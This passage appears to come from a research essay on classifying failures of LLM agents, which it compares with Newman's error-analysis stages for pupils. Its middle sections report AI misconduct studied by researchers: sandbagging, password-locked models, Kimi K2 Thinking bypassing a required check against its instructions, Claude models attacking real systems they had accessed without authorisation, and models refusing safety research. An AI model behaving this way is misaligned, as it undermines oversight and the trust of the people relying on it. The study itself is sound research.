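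If every step already has a fixed stage, raw agreement must be higher for the stage than for the step. Raters who choose the same step automatically agree on the stage, and some who choose different steps will too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly treats identifying the agent at fault as a coarser task than identifying the step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step.

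The advantage can disappear when raters assign the stage themselves. Qi and colleagues asked annotators to identify the critical step and one of five phases (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification). Pairs of annotators agreed less often on the phase than on the step.

| | Same step | Same phase |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service runs | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Coding runs, after the team dropped 24 | 66.7% | 61.8% |

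If both columns cover the same runs, two annotators chose the same step but put it in different phases in at least 7% of the customer-service comparisons. The language models' suggestions may have raised agreement on the step more than on the phase. Annotators may also have disagreed because a single step can span two phases, as in step 3 of the original cancelled order, which contained both a date conversion and a comparison.

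For CodeTracer, Li and colleagues had annotators assign a stage to every step in a run, which suggests a partial remedy. A team could fix those stage labels first and ask its raters to choose only the step. Raw agreement on the stage could then never be lower than raw agreement on the step. Kappa could still be lower, because raters match by chance more often when there are few categories. The people who assign the stages could still disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins.

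A team may need both labels: an exact step to replay a run, and a stage to count similar failures across runs.

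## Causes that belong to no stage

Reviewers can agree on which step went wrong and still find that no stage explains the failure. An agent may misread a date it normally reads correctly, decline a task it could do, or receive bad data from a tool. Newman kept three categories outside her sequence for causes like these. The definitions below follow Watson's summary of her scheme, and the examples are further variations on the cancelled order.

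| Newman's category | Definition | Counterpart for agents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The pupil could do every step but made a slip that is unlikely to recur | Variation between runs of the same task | The agent misreads the dates in one run out of ten |
| Motivation | The pupil could have solved the problem by trying | Refusal, deliberate underperformance or pursuit of another goal | The agent cancels neither order, to protect the shop's sales |
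| Question form | The presentation of the question caused the error | A faulty task, tool or harness | The shop's system returns the wrong delivery dates |

Watson points out that carelessness and poor motivation can cause an error at any of the five stages. Newman gave each error only one label, so her stage counts leave out the errors she called careless. Reviewers of transcripts can avoid this by recording the stage where an error happened and any outside cause in separate fields.

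### Watson's fifteen children

Watson, who taught at a primary school in Melbourne, gave 30 children of about seven a test of 16 arithmetic problems. Over the next three weeks he interviewed 15 of them about the problems they had got wrong. Teachers considered ten of the 15 weak at mathematics and five stronger. Newman's second request, to say what the question was asking, did not work with children this young. One boy replied "To get the answer", so Watson had the children show him their working with counters or beads.

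The 15 children had given 126 wrong or missing answers in the test. At the second attempt they got 36 right and 90 wrong. In 51 cases a child gave a different wrong answer from the one in the test, so at most 39 of the 126 errors were the same both times. For example, a boy called Joe had answered 6 to 3 × 4 in the test. In the interview he wrote 7 because he thought the question said to add, but the reason for his original answer is unknown.

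Newman and Clements classified the errors in the original test. If a pupil solved the problem in the interview, they assumed that carelessness or lack of motivation had caused the test error. Watson thought this unjustified, because he had often seen children change their method from one division sum to the next, or halfway through a sum. He classified only the errors children made in front of him, and recorded nothing for the 36 problems they now got right.

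Under this rule Watson found 4 careless errors among 90, or 4%, and none due to motivation. Newman's rule would have counted the 36 corrected answers as careless too, giving 40 of 126, or 32%, for the same children and the same answers. Watson thought the change of procedure was the main reason his figure was so much lower than Newman's and Clements's, though he allowed that young children may also be more willing to try.

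A residual category like this can therefore result from the procedure. The children may have done better in the interview because they were alone with a teacher in a quiet room, which has little to do with care. Watson's rule also has a drawback, since it leaves the causes of the 36 test errors unknown, though that describes the evidence accurately.

### Rerunning an agent

The nearest equivalent of Newman's second attempt is to run the agent again on the same task. If the second run succeeds, a reviewer following her rule would call the first failure careless. Three benchmarks from 2026 give enough detail to estimate how often this would happen.

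*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in artificial worlds, ran GPT and Claude three times on each of 20 worlds, with different random noise each time. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks using screenshots. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer tasks. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, in four of the five runs on two, and never on the other six.

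| Who made the attempts | Failures | Failures that another attempt put right |
|---|---|---|
| Watson's children | 126 | 36 (29%) |
| GPT and Claude, *Unsatz* | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| GPT-5 mini, *ComponentBench* | 132 | 24 (18%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, *cua-speedrun* | 32 | 2 (6%) |

The share of failures that a rerun corrects depends heavily on how hard the tasks are for the agent. A rerun will correct half of the failures on a task the agent solves half the time, and 90% of those on a task it solves nine times in ten. Newman's rule therefore attributes a larger share of failures to carelessness as the solver becomes more competent at the task. This may partly explain why carelessness and motivation accounted for a larger share of errors among Clements's average achievers than among his low achievers.

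A recent measure of AI models has the same flaw. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into consistent error and variation between samples, and reports variation as a share of the total. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that for multiple-choice answers this share is approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − c)

where m is the fraction of samples with the model's most common answer and c is the fraction with the correct answer. Whenever the most common answer is correct, m equals c and the share is 1. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for inconsistency. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the correct answer once, scores only 0.125. In three families of models, Graham and colleagues found that four other measures of inconsistency all fell from the smallest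 model to the largest.

Graham and colleagues also warn that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. For example, the date 12/03 can mean 12 March or 3 December. An agent that reads it differently from run to run would look careless under Newman's rule, although the shop's date format is at least partly to blame.

Rerunning only the failures creates a further bias. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Runs that the benchmark had originally recorded as failures tended to improve when repeated, and recorded successes tended to get worse. A team that reruns only failures will see the improvements but miss the losses. The children in Watson's study reworked only the problems they had got wrong, so nobody knows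 how many of their right answers would have changed. Of 40 reruns that followed a success on *Unsatz*, six failed.

### When a failure recurs

A second failure doesn't confirm the original diagnosis either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar actions in a similar order). Watson's 51 changed answers were wrong both times, but the children had evidently reached them differently.

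*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether a particular error recurs. It builds sibling tasks that differ in their details but leave room for the same error, and runs the agent on them. If the original error was forgetting to save a file, a run in which the agent tried to save the file and the write failed does not count. There are four possible verdicts:

- **Agent behavior:** the error recurs in at least a set share of the sibling tasks.
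- **Task-specific:** it recurs in none of them.
- **Weak:** it recurs in some, but in less than the set share.
- **Unverified:** there were too few tests to decide.

This is closer than a single rerun to Newman's definition of carelessness, which concerns whether the slip is likely to happen again.

Some types of failure recur much more often than others. *CausalDS* (2026) ran data-analysis agents three times on each task. Failures in the data science recurred in all three runs 51.9% of the time, compared with 35.6% for reasoning failures and 8.3% for tool or runtime failures. A team that counted only failures that recurred in all three runs would therefore keep about half of the data science failures but less than a tenth of the tool or runtime failures. The overall mix of failures was stable from one set of runs to the next, so a team can estimate how common each type is even though it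 cannot predict the outcome of a single run.

Several reruns are better evidence than one. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses them to sort model-task pairs into those that always succeed, those that always fail and those with mixed results. It treats consistent failure as a sign of inability and mixed results as a sign of unreliability. Mixed results are common, occurring within three attempts in 28.0% of pairs in *ScienceIDE* (2026).

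*Capable but Unreliable* also finds that when agents fail at a task they can do, they tend to drift gradually from the usual successful approach rather than make one early mistake. This finding depends on the assumption that differences between runs are random. If the finding is right, some failures have no single first error for a reviewer to label.

Results from reruns can reflect the model provider's service as well as the agent, however many reruns there are. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Scores for a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. The team fixed the agent versions, but the model providers' software and server load could change at any time. An agent may therefore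 succeed on a second try because the provider's service has recovered.

### Unable or unwilling

Newman's definition of poor motivation requires that the pupil could have solved the problem and did not try. A transcript contains only what the agent did and the reasons it gave, so a reader has to infer whether the agent was unable or unwilling.

The category also covers very different behaviour. An agent may openly refuse, or it may "sandbag" (deliberately perform below its ability in a test). Pursuit of another goal ranges from lazy shortcuts to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

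An apparent problem of motive can turn out to be a misunderstanding. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate worrying behaviour, lists ten cases that had more innocent explanations. Some Claude models refused to help with certain safety research, possibly because they took the requests for attempts to trick them. DeepSeek R1 seemed to underperform on purpose in a mathematics test. Its instructions came with a document about what would happen if it scored too well, and it often took this as an instruction to score badly. This error belongs under comprehension in Newman's terms, or under question form if the document was misleading.

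Clinical neuropsychologists use multiple-choice questions to test people who may be feigning inability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance. Someone who scores far below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. On 100 two-option questions, a guesser would get 30 or fewer right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

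A score far below chance is therefore strong evidence that a model can do the task, but a model that scores near chance may still be able to do it. Small language models told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions rather than systematically avoiding the right answers. Most agent tasks also have no chance level to compare a score with. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that works on a series of scores, which a reviewer with one transcript would not have.

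*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well investigators can make this distinction. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and three had odd but harmless habits. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After a further 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

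Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. An improvement after training can therefore come from either a hidden ability or a new one. The exercise involved few models and one team of investigators, and the models had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts.

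### Changing one thing and running again

Aditya and Gerson investigated several cases of suspicious behaviour and found that the best way to test a suspected motive was to change one feature of the task and rerun it. In one case, a user asked the model Kimi K2.5 to make a funding email as persuasive as possible. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority, and in 65% of runs the model raised concerns about this in the email to investors. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with routine content, the model never raised concerns. When they removed only the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%, a much larger drop than from any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, so a reviewer who judged the importance of its reasons by counting how often it stated them would have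 been wrong.

The essay on warning shots describes a similar investigation of apparent laziness. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to add an automatic check to some software and save the change, but existing errors in the code blocked it from saving. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

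The investigators tested whether the model took the shortcut to avoid effort or because it had misunderstood the task. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never said that another agent in the same position ought to leave the errors alone, although a model that had misunderstood the task would be expected to say so sometimes. Both results suggest that the model was unwilling to do the work. The investigators also gave it a chance to hide the shortcut from a later review, and it did not take that chance more often in runs where it had cheated. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence that the model knew the user would object. They added that the model could have recognised the test or found it confusing.

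Each such experiment has weaknesses, because changing the task may alter more than the investigator intended. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, therefore relies on independent experiments that support the same conclusion.

Anthropic had to revise an inference of this kind in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have believed their targets were simulated, because they often said so in their recorded reasoning. It later acknowledged that the models' own statements did not justify such a strong claim.

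Anthropic's staff reran the models from points in the original transcripts after editing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model stopped its attack in the original run when it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, which suggests that good behaviour in a single run, like a careless error, may not be representative.

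### Faults in the task, the tools and the harness

The incidents at Anthropic combined a fault in the test environment with faults in the agents. A reviewer who can record only one cause has to leave out either the open internet connection or the model's disregard of the evidence.

Faults outside the agent can also go unnoticed. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of all 184 failed runs in the Who&When benchmark for signs of a crash. In 26 of the 58 runs by a hand-designed team of agents, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. They found no such crashes in the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams.

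The benchmark attributes four of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to another agent. Some of these labels may be reasonable, because an agent could have ruined the run before the crash. But correcting the blamed step might not have rescued the run, since the filter could have blocked the same request again.

The stage percentages depend on how such runs are classified. Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled 95 failures in detail, 16 of which ended with an answer from the harness. They recorded this in a separate field and still assigned each run to the phase of its earliest relevant fault. The table compares this method with two alternatives. "Planning and execution" combines their two most common phases, and some entries are ranges because the published totals do not break down the 16 runs by phase.

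| Treatment of the 16 runs | Runs counted | Scope and authorize | Planning and execution | Terminate and hand off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the earliest fault, as published | 95 | 14% | 61% | 1% |
| Label the harness's answer as the failure | 95 | 14% | 45–59% | 17–18% |
| Drop the runs | 79 | 16% | 54–71% | 0–1% |

Final delivery is either the rarest source of failure or a fairly common one, depending on how harness faults are classified. Recording them in a separate field is the safest option, because readers can then calculate the stage counts under other classifications.

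Yeh and colleagues took the opposite approach and dropped 12 of 100 failed runs before labelling the rest. Some of the 12 had failed only because a search tool always timed out, and others had empty logs. If a stage accounts for 22 of the remaining 88 failures, its share is 25%, but it would be 22% if all 100 runs were counted. Dropping these runs preserves the proportions between the agent's own errors, which suits a study of agents, but an organisation deciding what to repair would miss the broken search tool.

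Automatic retries can remove failures before they are counted. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a study of agents that run engineering simulations, the software retried after temporary infrastructure failures, so these failures were not counted. If a retry restarts the whole task, it also gives the agent another chance to avoid its own mistakes.

The line between an agent's fault and an outside fault is often unclear. Yeh and colleagues count mishandling a tool's error message as an agent error, so the same timeout can be classed as either, depending on what the agent does next. Limits on time or turns raise a similar problem. In *ScienceIDE*, Qwen used up its budget in 37.3% of attempts, which could mean that it was repeating steps without making progress or that the budget was too small.

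The task may be at fault, which is why Wang, Xie and Huo discarded 136 of their 500 coding runs before labelling. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tests for agents, advises authors to suspect the task when several agents reach the same wrong answer, or when every agent fails on something other than the intended difficulty.

If many agents give the same wrong answer, that is a reason to inspect the task, but it doesn't prove the task is faulty. Many pupils gave the same wrong answer to 940 − 586, a clear question, because they had learned the same faulty method. If most agents cancelled order B but chose correctly once the months were spelled out, the date format must have contributed to the error. Whether to call that a fault in the task or in the agents would still depend on whether the agents should have been able to interpret the shop's dates.

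## Whether staged categories make reviewers agree more

The four reviewers of the cancelled order described the transcript accurately and still named different errors. If their codebook had listed stages in a fixed order and told them to record the earliest one that broke down, most of them would have chosen the misread dates. The argument for staging generalises from cases like this:

1. Ordered categories give reviewers a rule for choosing among several errors.
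2. Reviewers who follow the rule stop disagreeing about which error to record.
3. Little disagreement remains once they have settled on the same error.

If all three premises hold, reviewers using staged categories should agree more than reviewers using an unordered list. No published study seems to have tested this directly by comparing agreement under the two kinds of scheme on the same transcripts. Studies that measured agreement for other reasons provide some evidence on each premise.

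### MAST and its kappa of 0.88

The best-known list of agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which lists 14 ways that teams of agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five systems, described each failure they found, and compared each new description with the existing ones until further transcripts added nothing new. This took each annotator more than 20 hours. The team then grouped the descriptions into failure modes.

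Three annotators tested the draft list on five transcripts, marking each failure mode as present or absent. The average kappa between them was 0.24. They then rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted modes until they agreed on every mode in all five transcripts. On five new transcripts kappa was 0.92, and on a further five it was 0.84.

Three annotators labeled 15 transcripts over three rounds, with an average kappa of 0.67. The published headline gives a kappa of 0.88 for the 15 transcripts, but that figure averages only the last two rounds, which covered ten. The team also reports a kappa of 0.79 on transcripts from two systems it had not used to build the list of categories.

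| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | Repeating steps (17%); not following the task requirements (11%); not recognising that the task is complete (10%); losing context (3%); not following the assigned role (0.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 37% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (14%); proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (12%); drifting off the task (7%); restarting the conversation (2%); withholding information (2%); ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
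| Task verification | 21% | Stopping too early (8%); checking incompletely or not at all (7%); checking incorrectly (7%) |

A language model assigned most of the labels behind these shares. The categories have also changed between versions. A workshop abstract from the same project, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, describes 18 failure modes in four categories, one of them for organisational breakdowns. Later work by some of the same researchers calls the first category "system design" instead of "specification issues". Shares by category can therefore be compared only between studies that used the same version.

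MAST also places its modes in three phases (before, during and after execution) according to where their root causes typically arise, and some modes span more than one phase. Step repetition, for example, happens during the run but counts as a specification issue, a category that reflects design choices made beforehand. Cemri, Pan and colleagues attribute the repetition to rigid turn-taking rules.

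MAST groups its failure modes into phases and has high agreement between annotators, but the phases did not produce that agreement. Annotators marked every mode they found, so they never had to choose one error over another, and they didn't have to choose a category because each mode already belonged to one.

Annotators using the MAST list also avoid a judgement that Newman's stages require. Cemri, Pan and colleagues asked ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, for a standard Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day. The program used a small fixed list of words, and still did after the team explicitly ruled that out. Under MAST, an annotator can record that the agents did not follow the task requirements. Under Newman's stages, the annotator would have to decide whether the agents misunderstood the request (comprehension) or understood it and chose a poor method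 (transformation). The coders in the Indonesian study agreed least on these two stages, so a high kappa for MAST is little reason to expect one for a scheme that separates them.

### Whether an order settles which error counts

An order of stages helps reviewers only if their codebook includes a rule for using it, and codebooks can have opposite rules for the same order. Suppose one agent misreads the delivery dates, and a second agent, whose job is to check cancellations, approves one that is wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues would record the misreading, because they regard verification as a last line of defence and attribute a failure to its origin, even if a verifier should have caught it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which introduces the TraceElephant benchmark, does not treat a mistake as decisive while a later agent responsible for correcting it still can, so its annotators would record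 the approval.

Reviewers can also apply a rule such as "record the earliest error that contributed to the failure" without stages, because it requires only numbered steps. Stages help when two errors share a step. At step 3 of the cancelled order, the agent misread the dates and also failed to check which convention the shop used. Both errors have the same step number, but reviewers using a codebook that places comprehension before verification would record the misreading.

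Whether such a rule leads reviewers to the same error depends on how many errors they both notice. Suppose a run contains three errors, and two reviewers, working independently, each have the same chance of noticing any one of them. Without the rule, each reviewer names a random error from those they noticed, and with it, each names the earliest one they noticed. The table shows how often they would name the same error.

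| Chance of noticing each error | No rule | Earliest-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 26% | 33% |

The rule helps a lot when reviewers miss nothing, but makes little difference when they miss half the errors. Real reviewers should do somewhat better, because some errors are obvious to everyone.

The published evidence is mixed. Qi and colleagues' annotators, who had a rule of this kind, chose the same step 91% of the time on customer-service runs, though they had also seen suggestions from language models. In MP-Bench, 56% of the steps flagged by at least one of the three experts were flagged by only one. Three reviewers who each noticed half the errors would produce 43%, so the experts agreed even less than the reviewers in the bottom row. Some of that gap reflects different opinions about what counts as an error, which a rule about order doesn't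 address.

### What remains once reviewers agree on the error

The premise that little disagreement remains is the weakest of the three. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests it unusually directly, with a collection of 1,821 records of agents playing text games, doing simulated household chores, shopping and planning trips. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the range of steps where each failure occurred and assigned it a failure mode. They also marked a failure as "core" if it had directly caused the run to fail or prevented a significant gain in score.

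Huang and colleagues measured agreement on the failure mode only where both models had marked a core failure in largely the same place. This removes most disagreements about which error counts as the core failure, as a perfect tie-breaking rule would. Kappa for the failure mode still ranged only from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six kinds of task.

They suggest that kappa was lowest for two kinds of task, BabyAI and Jericho, because those had more complex lists of failure modes. The number of modes doesn't explain the low kappas, though. BabyAI had nine modes and a kappa of 0.23, and Jericho had six and a kappa of 0.30, while ScienceWorld had 15 and a kappa of 0.53. Some modes must be harder to tell apart than others. Human raters might agree more than these two models did, but both models started from the same draft annotation, which should have raised their agreement.

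People also disagree about errors that have already been identified for them. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why small language models produce wrong answers. The team had already identified the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in each output, so the two annotators did not have to choose which error to examine. They judged whether the error was explained by a map of each input word's influence, by a more detailed map of the model's internal states, or by neither.

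Before they discussed the categories, the annotators agreed on 71% of 21 instruction-following cases, 50% of 16 mathematics cases and 47% of 19 coding cases. They also classified the cause of each error as too little weight on relevant words, too much weight on irrelevant ones, or both. Initial agreement on the cause ranged from 39% to 58%. The samples are small and the task is quite different from reviewing a transcript, but none of this disagreement can have come from annotators choosing different errors to classify.

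Qi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement about the phase would remain if annotators of agent transcripts always chose the same step. On the customer-service runs, pairs of annotators disagreed about the phase in 16% of comparisons. In at least 7.2% of all comparisons, they disagreed about the phase but had apparently chosen the same step. So even with a perfect rule for choosing the step, at least 45% of the disagreements about phase would have remained. On the coding runs that the team kept, the minimum is 13%.

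One reason reviewers disagree is that a single event can fit several categories. In an example from Cemri, Pan and colleagues, an agent that operates a phone app knows the username format that a login requires but doesn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor doesn't ask, and its login attempts keep failing. Both "withholding information" and "proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking" fit this event. They describe the same breakdown in communication, so their order in a list wouldn't show which fits better.

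Sometimes the transcript lacks the evidence needed to classify a failure. TraceElephant examines the 184 failed runs in Who&When and concludes that developers could not reliably identify the responsible agent and step in at least 21% of them. The logs of these runs contain what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. An agent that ignored a message and an agent that never received it can leave the same output, so a reviewer using a staged scheme would still have to guess which occurred.

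### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

Two other recent studies report fairly high agreement. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people independently reviewed each draft against the full transcript. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed debates between language models, which three people labeled. The study measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two raters both gave divided by the number that either gave.

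| Study | What the raters labelled | Sample | Raters and procedure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri, Pan and colleagues | Whether each failure mode was present | 15 transcripts, in three rounds of five | Three people, who revised the list after the first round | Kappa 0.24, then 0.92 and 0.84 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | The responsible agent and the decisive step | 220 failed transcripts | Three people, before discussion | Alpha 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step |
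| Huang and colleagues | The failure mode | Matched core failures from 1,821 runs | Two language models with the same draft | Kappa 0.23 to 0.64 |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Several labels for how each failure developed | 1,184 failed runs | Two people reviewing a model's draft | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Tan and colleagues | Which analysis explained a given error | 56 cases before calibration, 34 after | Two people | 47% to 71% before, 88% after |
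| Pitre and colleagues | Every type of failure that applied | 200 failed debates | Three people | Jaccard 0.82 for broad types, 0.73 for detailed ones |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly. MAST could place near the bottom or near the top, depending on which round is used. The kappas from *BenchTrace* leave out disagreements about where a failure occurred, whereas the alpha of 0.64 from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* measures exactly those. For BabyAI, nearly half of the core failures that either model marked had no match from the other, so they were left out of the kappa.

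Tan and colleagues report agreement as raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. In one set of 20 instruction-following cases, the three causes of error accounted for 70%, 5% and 25% of the cases. Two people guessing at those rates would agree more than half the time.

The samples may also be smaller than they look, because alpha can be calculated only from transcripts that more than one annotator read. The annotators for TraceElephant divided the 220 transcripts evenly among themselves for the first round, and the published protocol does not state how many had more than one reader.

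None of the six studies had a comparison group that used a different scheme. Even if the agreement figures were all on the same scale, a high value could come from clear categories, easy transcripts, experienced raters or a helpful procedure.

### Fewer categories and shared drafts

Merging categories raises raw agreement without improving the raters' judgment. Suppose two raters use each of Newman's five stages equally often and agree on 70 of 100 transcripts. In 20 of the 30 disagreements, one rater chooses "comprehension" and the other "transformation". If the team merges those two stages, the raters agree on 90 transcripts and kappa rises from about 0.63 to 0.86, because they no longer have to tell a misunderstanding from a bad choice of method.

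As is usual, the Jaccard figures from Pitre and colleagues show higher agreement on six broad types than on the detailed types beneath them. A team that replaces a list of 14 failure modes with five stages should therefore expect some improvement in raw agreement from the shorter list alone. The team would have to compare the stages with five unordered categories to find out whether the order helps.

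A shared draft can have a similar effect through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Suppose two reviewers working alone agree on 60% of transcripts, and each would also agree with a model's draft on 60%. If each sees the draft and accepts it without much thought on half the transcripts, chosen independently, both will accept it on a quarter of them and so agree on all of those. On the rest they still agree 60% of the time, so overall agreement rises to 70%, although neither reviewer's judgement has improved.

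Anchoring on the draft may have raised the kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 from Zhao, Li and colleagues. However, their annotators read the full transcripts and checked the evidence, and a draft that points to the right evidence may lead both reviewers to a better answer. Either effect could raise kappa, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart. To find out, a team could have reviewers label a random sample of transcripts without the draft and compare agreement on the two sets. Reporting how often reviewers changed the draft would also help.

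*BenchTrace* shows that anchoring doesn't guarantee high agreement. Its two models received the same draft but still often assigned different failure modes.

### Knowing how the run ended

Reviewers of failed runs nearly always know that the run failed, which can make an early decision look worse than it did at the time. Zhao, Li and colleagues looked back from the end of each failed run and marked three points: the decisive error, the point where the run became unrecoverable (the agent never got back on track), and the first outward sign of trouble. The medians were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16. A reviewer who knows the ending may call the decision at step 7 an obvious mistake, even though the agent had no sign of trouble for several more steps. Two reviewers who share this hindsight may agree closely and still both be too harsh.

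Pitre and colleagues reported error labels for 500 debates that had ended in the right answer. The labelling instructions did not reveal how the debates ended, and 91.2% of the debates received at least one error label. The table compares how often some error types appeared in these debates and in failed ones.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
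| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing (a subtype) | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were as common in debates that succeeded as in debates that failed. Under a rule that favours early stages, a reviewer who finds a reasoning error near the start of a failed debate may assign the failure to that stage, even though similar errors often did no harm. Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed debates differ from successful ones mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

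However, this contrast is probably overstated. The labels for the failed debates came from summaries of how each debate had failed, so hindsight could affect them but not the labels for the successful ones. "Failed recovery" is also an easy label to apply to any debate that contains an error and ends with the wrong answer. A fairer comparison would hide the outcome of every debate during labeling.

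Reviewers need to know the outcome to decide which errors were consequential, but they could first list errors without knowing how the run ended. They would then learn the outcome and choose from their list, recording separately any error they noticed only in hindsight. Agreement on the first list would measure how well reviewers recognise errors, and agreement on the final choice would measure how well they apply the rule.

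### Practice and repeated revision

Calibration can greatly increase agreement even when the categories stay the same. After Tan and colleagues' annotators discussed their definitions, agreement on coding cases rose from 47% on the first 19 cases to 88% on 34 later ones. The later cases appear to be new, since the two sets together account for all 53 usable coding failures. The 95% confidence intervals (27% to 68% before, 73% to 95% after) don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

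Agreement among MAST's annotators rose from 0.24 to 0.92, but discussion may have contributed as much as better categories. The annotators revised the categories while talking through their disagreements, so the two effects can't be separated. They used new transcripts in the later rounds, which shows that they hadn't simply memorised the right answers for the first five transcripts. But they had just spent hours agreeing on what each failure mode meant, which newcomers would not have done.

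Repeatedly revising a taxonomy towards a target creates another problem. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, which generates a list of failure types for a particular system from that system's transcripts. Four language models label five transcripts with the draft list. The software accepts the list if average kappa for the broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or renames types and tries again with new transcripts, for up to five rounds.

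With only five transcripts in a round, a list can pass by luck. Suppose its true kappa is 0.65, the revisions don't improve it, and the estimates vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each round then has about a 25% chance of reaching 0.75, and at least one of five rounds will reach it about 77% of the time. The kappa from that round will be higher than the list's true kappa. A team can avoid this by finalizing the list and then measuring agreement once more on a larger set of transcripts, preferably with raters who didn't help write it.

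Revision can also raise agreement by making the categories less meaningful, since the easiest way to settle a disagreement about two categories is to merge them. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures consistent use, not correctness, so they also compared AdaMAST's labels with those of human experts on a separate set of transcripts. Kappa with the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.52 for a list written by people.

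One experiment compared AdaMAST's usual three-part organisation with a flat list of codes. Agents that used the organised version scored 3.3 percentage points higher on one test and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. The experiment provides little evidence about whether stages make raters agree more, because the three parts have no order and it measured agents' scores rather than agreement between raters.

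### Ordered categories outside AI

Education researchers have used ordered categories for much longer. *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (Coleman, 2017) reviews 21 studies, most of which use Bloom's taxonomy. Bloom's six levels of thinking run from knowledge and comprehension up to synthesis and evaluation, and raters use them to classify exam questions, teaching aims and students' work. The levels are ordered by complexity, so a higher level doesn't have to come later in time.

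Reliability was moderate to high in most of the studies, but it varied widely. In a 2009 study by Valcke and colleagues, two raters classified 282 messages from a group discussion in mathematics and reached a kappa of 0.95. Karpen and Welch (2016) asked 21 pharmacy lecturers to classify six questions, each aimed at a particular level, and alpha was only 0.25. Some of the other high figures are correlations, which can be high even when one rater consistently chooses a higher level than the other.

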